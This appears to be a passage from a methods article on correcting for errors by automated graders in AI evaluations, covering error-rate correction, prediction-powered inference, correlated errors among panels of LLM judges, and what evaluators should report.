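It is doubtful that the error rates can be reused. As mentioned earlier, the HarmBench classifier was noticeably less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In data from a TREC track, Goldberg and colleagues found that the assessors had recognized 17 of 38 relevant documents from one system (45%) and 14 of 50 from another (28%). That difference could be due to chance. However, the assessors had also called more than half of each system's results relevant. With such low sensitivities, this would be possible only if they had accepted irrelevant documents at an even higher rate, and the check showed that they had not. The formula therefore gave both systems a precision above 100%. Goldberg and colleagues replace impossible estimates with the nearest possible value, 0 or 100%. An evaluator who does this should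 say so, because an impossible estimate suggests that the error rates do not fit the data.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and checked the model on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get its confidence intervals, the study redrew the error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times, which accounts for the small size of the check. The intervals are still valid only if the same error rates hold for all 65,704 pairs that the model classified, an assumption the paper states.

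The formula can't help when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch for which the grader reported a 0% failure rate, and concludes that without human data, nobody can say how high the true rate might be. With human data, we can estimate an upper limit. If a grader flags none of 1,000 outputs, its long-run flag rate is probably below 0.3%. If human review has also shown that it catches one failure in five, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

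### A difference that vanished

At eBay, correcting for grader error overturned a conclusion that search results had improved. Hired judges had rated 62.6% of top-three results relevant in a sample of searches from January 2015, and 63.9% in a sample from February. The p-value was 0.011, so a gap this large would be unlikely if nothing had changed. An in-house expert then rechecked 143 of the judgments. The hired judges had accepted 43 of the 59 results that the expert found relevant and rejected 67 of the 84 that the expert found irrelevant. Correction raised the scores to 80.5% and 82.8%. The gap was wider, but the p-value rose to 0.841, and Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a difference had been illusory.

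That conclusion is probably too strong. Each corrected score is uncertain by about ±18 percentage points, almost entirely because the sensitivity estimate comes from only 59 results. But both scores use the same estimate, so if it is too low, both corrected scores are too high and February still comes out ahead. Over the plausible range of error rates, February's corrected lead varies from about 1.9 to 3.3 points. The p-value of 0.841 comes from treating the errors in the two scores as independent. Goldberg and colleagues themselves show that when the error rates are known exactly, the correction doesn't change statistical significance.

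A better reason to doubt the improvement is that the contractor may have used different judges in the two months. A rise of only 1.5 points in the judges' sensitivity would have produced the whole difference, and a sample of 59 relevant results is far too small to rule that out. eBay would have needed a large rechecked sample from each month.

The correction also requires a standard for what counts as a right answer. Under eBay's guidelines, basketball shoes are not relevant to the search "basketball", so a judge who accepts them has made an error. On a disputed safety question, the grader's error rates and the corrected failure rate both depend on which standard is used.

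### Combining a few human grades with many model grades

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that error rates carry over from one model to another. People grade a fresh random sample of each model's outputs, and the grader grades that sample along with many other outputs. The estimated average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\right)$$

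where $h_j$ is the human grade of output $j$ in the sample of $n$, $g_j$ is the grader's verdict on the same output, and $g_i$ is its verdict on one of $N$ others. The first term is the ordinary human estimate. The bracket adjusts it for luck in the draw, and the weight $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment.

Suppose that people read 1,500 outputs and find 18 failures, or 1.2%. The grader flags 3.2% of these outputs but 2.8% of 100,000 others, so failures are probably more common in the sample than in the rest. With $\lambda = 0.29$, the estimate becomes 1.2 - 0.29 × (3.2 - 2.8), or about 1.1%.

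For any fixed weight, this estimate is right on average even if the grader is badly biased, but a poor weight makes it less precise. With the grader from the earlier example and a true rate of 1%, human grades alone give ±0.50 points. Using the grader at full weight ($\lambda = 1$) gives ±0.74, which is worse than ignoring the grader. The best weight, 0.29, gives ±0.44. The evaluator can estimate the best weight from the sample itself.

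Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on comparisons of translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so about 30% of the time when they were based only on one model grader's scores. Intervals combining model and human scores came close to 95% and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Having the two systems translate different texts, rather than the same ones, increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11 to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues also warn that with few human labels, the usual significance test can indicate differences that don't exist.

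When there are many model grades, the share of human labels that the method saves is roughly the square of the correlation between human and model grades. In the running example this is 22%, so people read about 1,200 outputs instead of 1,500. The saving can be small even with a recent grader. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, this level of agreement would save only about 13% of the labels. The study addresses this by predicting where the grader will agree with people and using its verdicts only there.

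In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a pass/fail grader errs at least as often as the model under test fails, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels, however many model grades are available. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the grader would have to be wrong on fewer than 1% of outputs for the saving to exceed half. The grader in the example is wrong on about 2.2%. If its specificity were 0.999 instead of 0.98, the saving would rise from 22% to about 71%.

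In their experiments, the possible saving was below half, and often far below, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. In the example, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time but saves nothing. The limit matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when a grader can run a program's tests. Dorner and colleagues also note that the grader's bias can differ so much between models that evaluators have to estimate it again for each one.

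The human sample usually has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method assume earlier results did not influence which items people grade. A leaderboard that sends voters more comparisons between closely ranked models breaks that assumption and needs one of the newer versions.

Evaluators can calculate in advance how many human ratings they need for a given precision, using a method from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). The paper accepts model ratings in place of human ones in some low-stakes settings, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

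### What a panel of graders adds

Several graders seem like a cheap alternative to more human labels. But a majority vote removes only their independent errors, not the ones most of them share. One way to measure the problem is to ask how many independent graders a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of graders and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten graders count as ten independent graders if the correlation is zero, but as only 1.8 if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more graders can never raise the count above two.

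In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about how short texts relate to each other, each with labels from 100 people. Together, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent graders. On one set, their combined vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. On the other two, the best model beat the combined vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though an evaluator needs human labels to know which model is best. When all nine agreed on the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

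Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels on 400 general comparisons between answers and 300 comparisons about safety:

| Panel | Independent graders' worth, general | Average member and majority vote, general | Independent graders' worth, safety | Average member and majority vote, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 66%, 71% | 2.3 | 65%, 69% |
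| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92%, 93% | 1.4 | 71%, 68% |
| The five open models and six leading ones | 3.8 | 78%, 92% | 3.1 | 67%, 71% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on the general comparisons and 0.60 on safety. On safety, their majority vote was three points less accurate than the average member, though 300 comparisons are too few to be sure the drop is real. On the general comparisons, adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, up from 1.9, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies did slightly better without the others, at 93.3%.

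*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It also found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. In Hossain and colleagues' data, however, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Choosing graders from different companies is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

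Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, graders that each erred independently on 5% of comparisons would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33, because they would usually all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled comparisons. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the small open models, which make many more errors themselves. On safety comparisons, a shared "error" may also be a reasonable disagreement with the labellers.

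Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten graders each vote on 100 prompts, they produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, counting every vote as independent produced a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each prompt counted once.

A panel can still be useful as the grader in prediction-powered inference. The human sample then corrects the errors that the panel's members share, unless the human graders make them too.

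### What to report

Readers can't apply or check any of these corrections unless the evaluator says where the labels came from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) does this well. It reports that people scored only 15 of the 54 items in its "ground truth" and that a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so its agreement figures mostly show how well one model agrees with another. It also states that all its graders belong to one model family and that each pass rate comes from a single run. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) lists the sample, grader and scoring method for every run, and states that no person audited the scoring decisions.

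Evaluators should keep every label from every person and grader, not just the majority verdict. Other researchers can then measure how far the graders' errors are correlated, or recalculate the failure rate under a stricter standard. If graders compare two answers, the labels should include both orders. Evaluators should also report how often verdicts changed when they repeated the grading, and give each grader's results separately, because an average of three graders doesn't show when only one of them puts a model first.

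Confidence intervals should account for the choice of prompts, which mattered more than noise between runs in Ayyagari's tests. Resampling the prompts, as Ayyagari did, produces such intervals if each prompt keeps all its votes and runs. If two models often swap ranks across the resamples, the leaderboard should show them as tied.

For the running example, a report could give the model's estimated failure rate as 1.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.6%. It would also state that one clinician read 1,500 randomly chosen outputs, and list the grader's version, its instructions and the number of outputs it graded. The interval doesn't account for disagreement between clinicians, so if a second clinician read the same 1,500 outputs and found 30 failures instead of 18, the report should give both rates.
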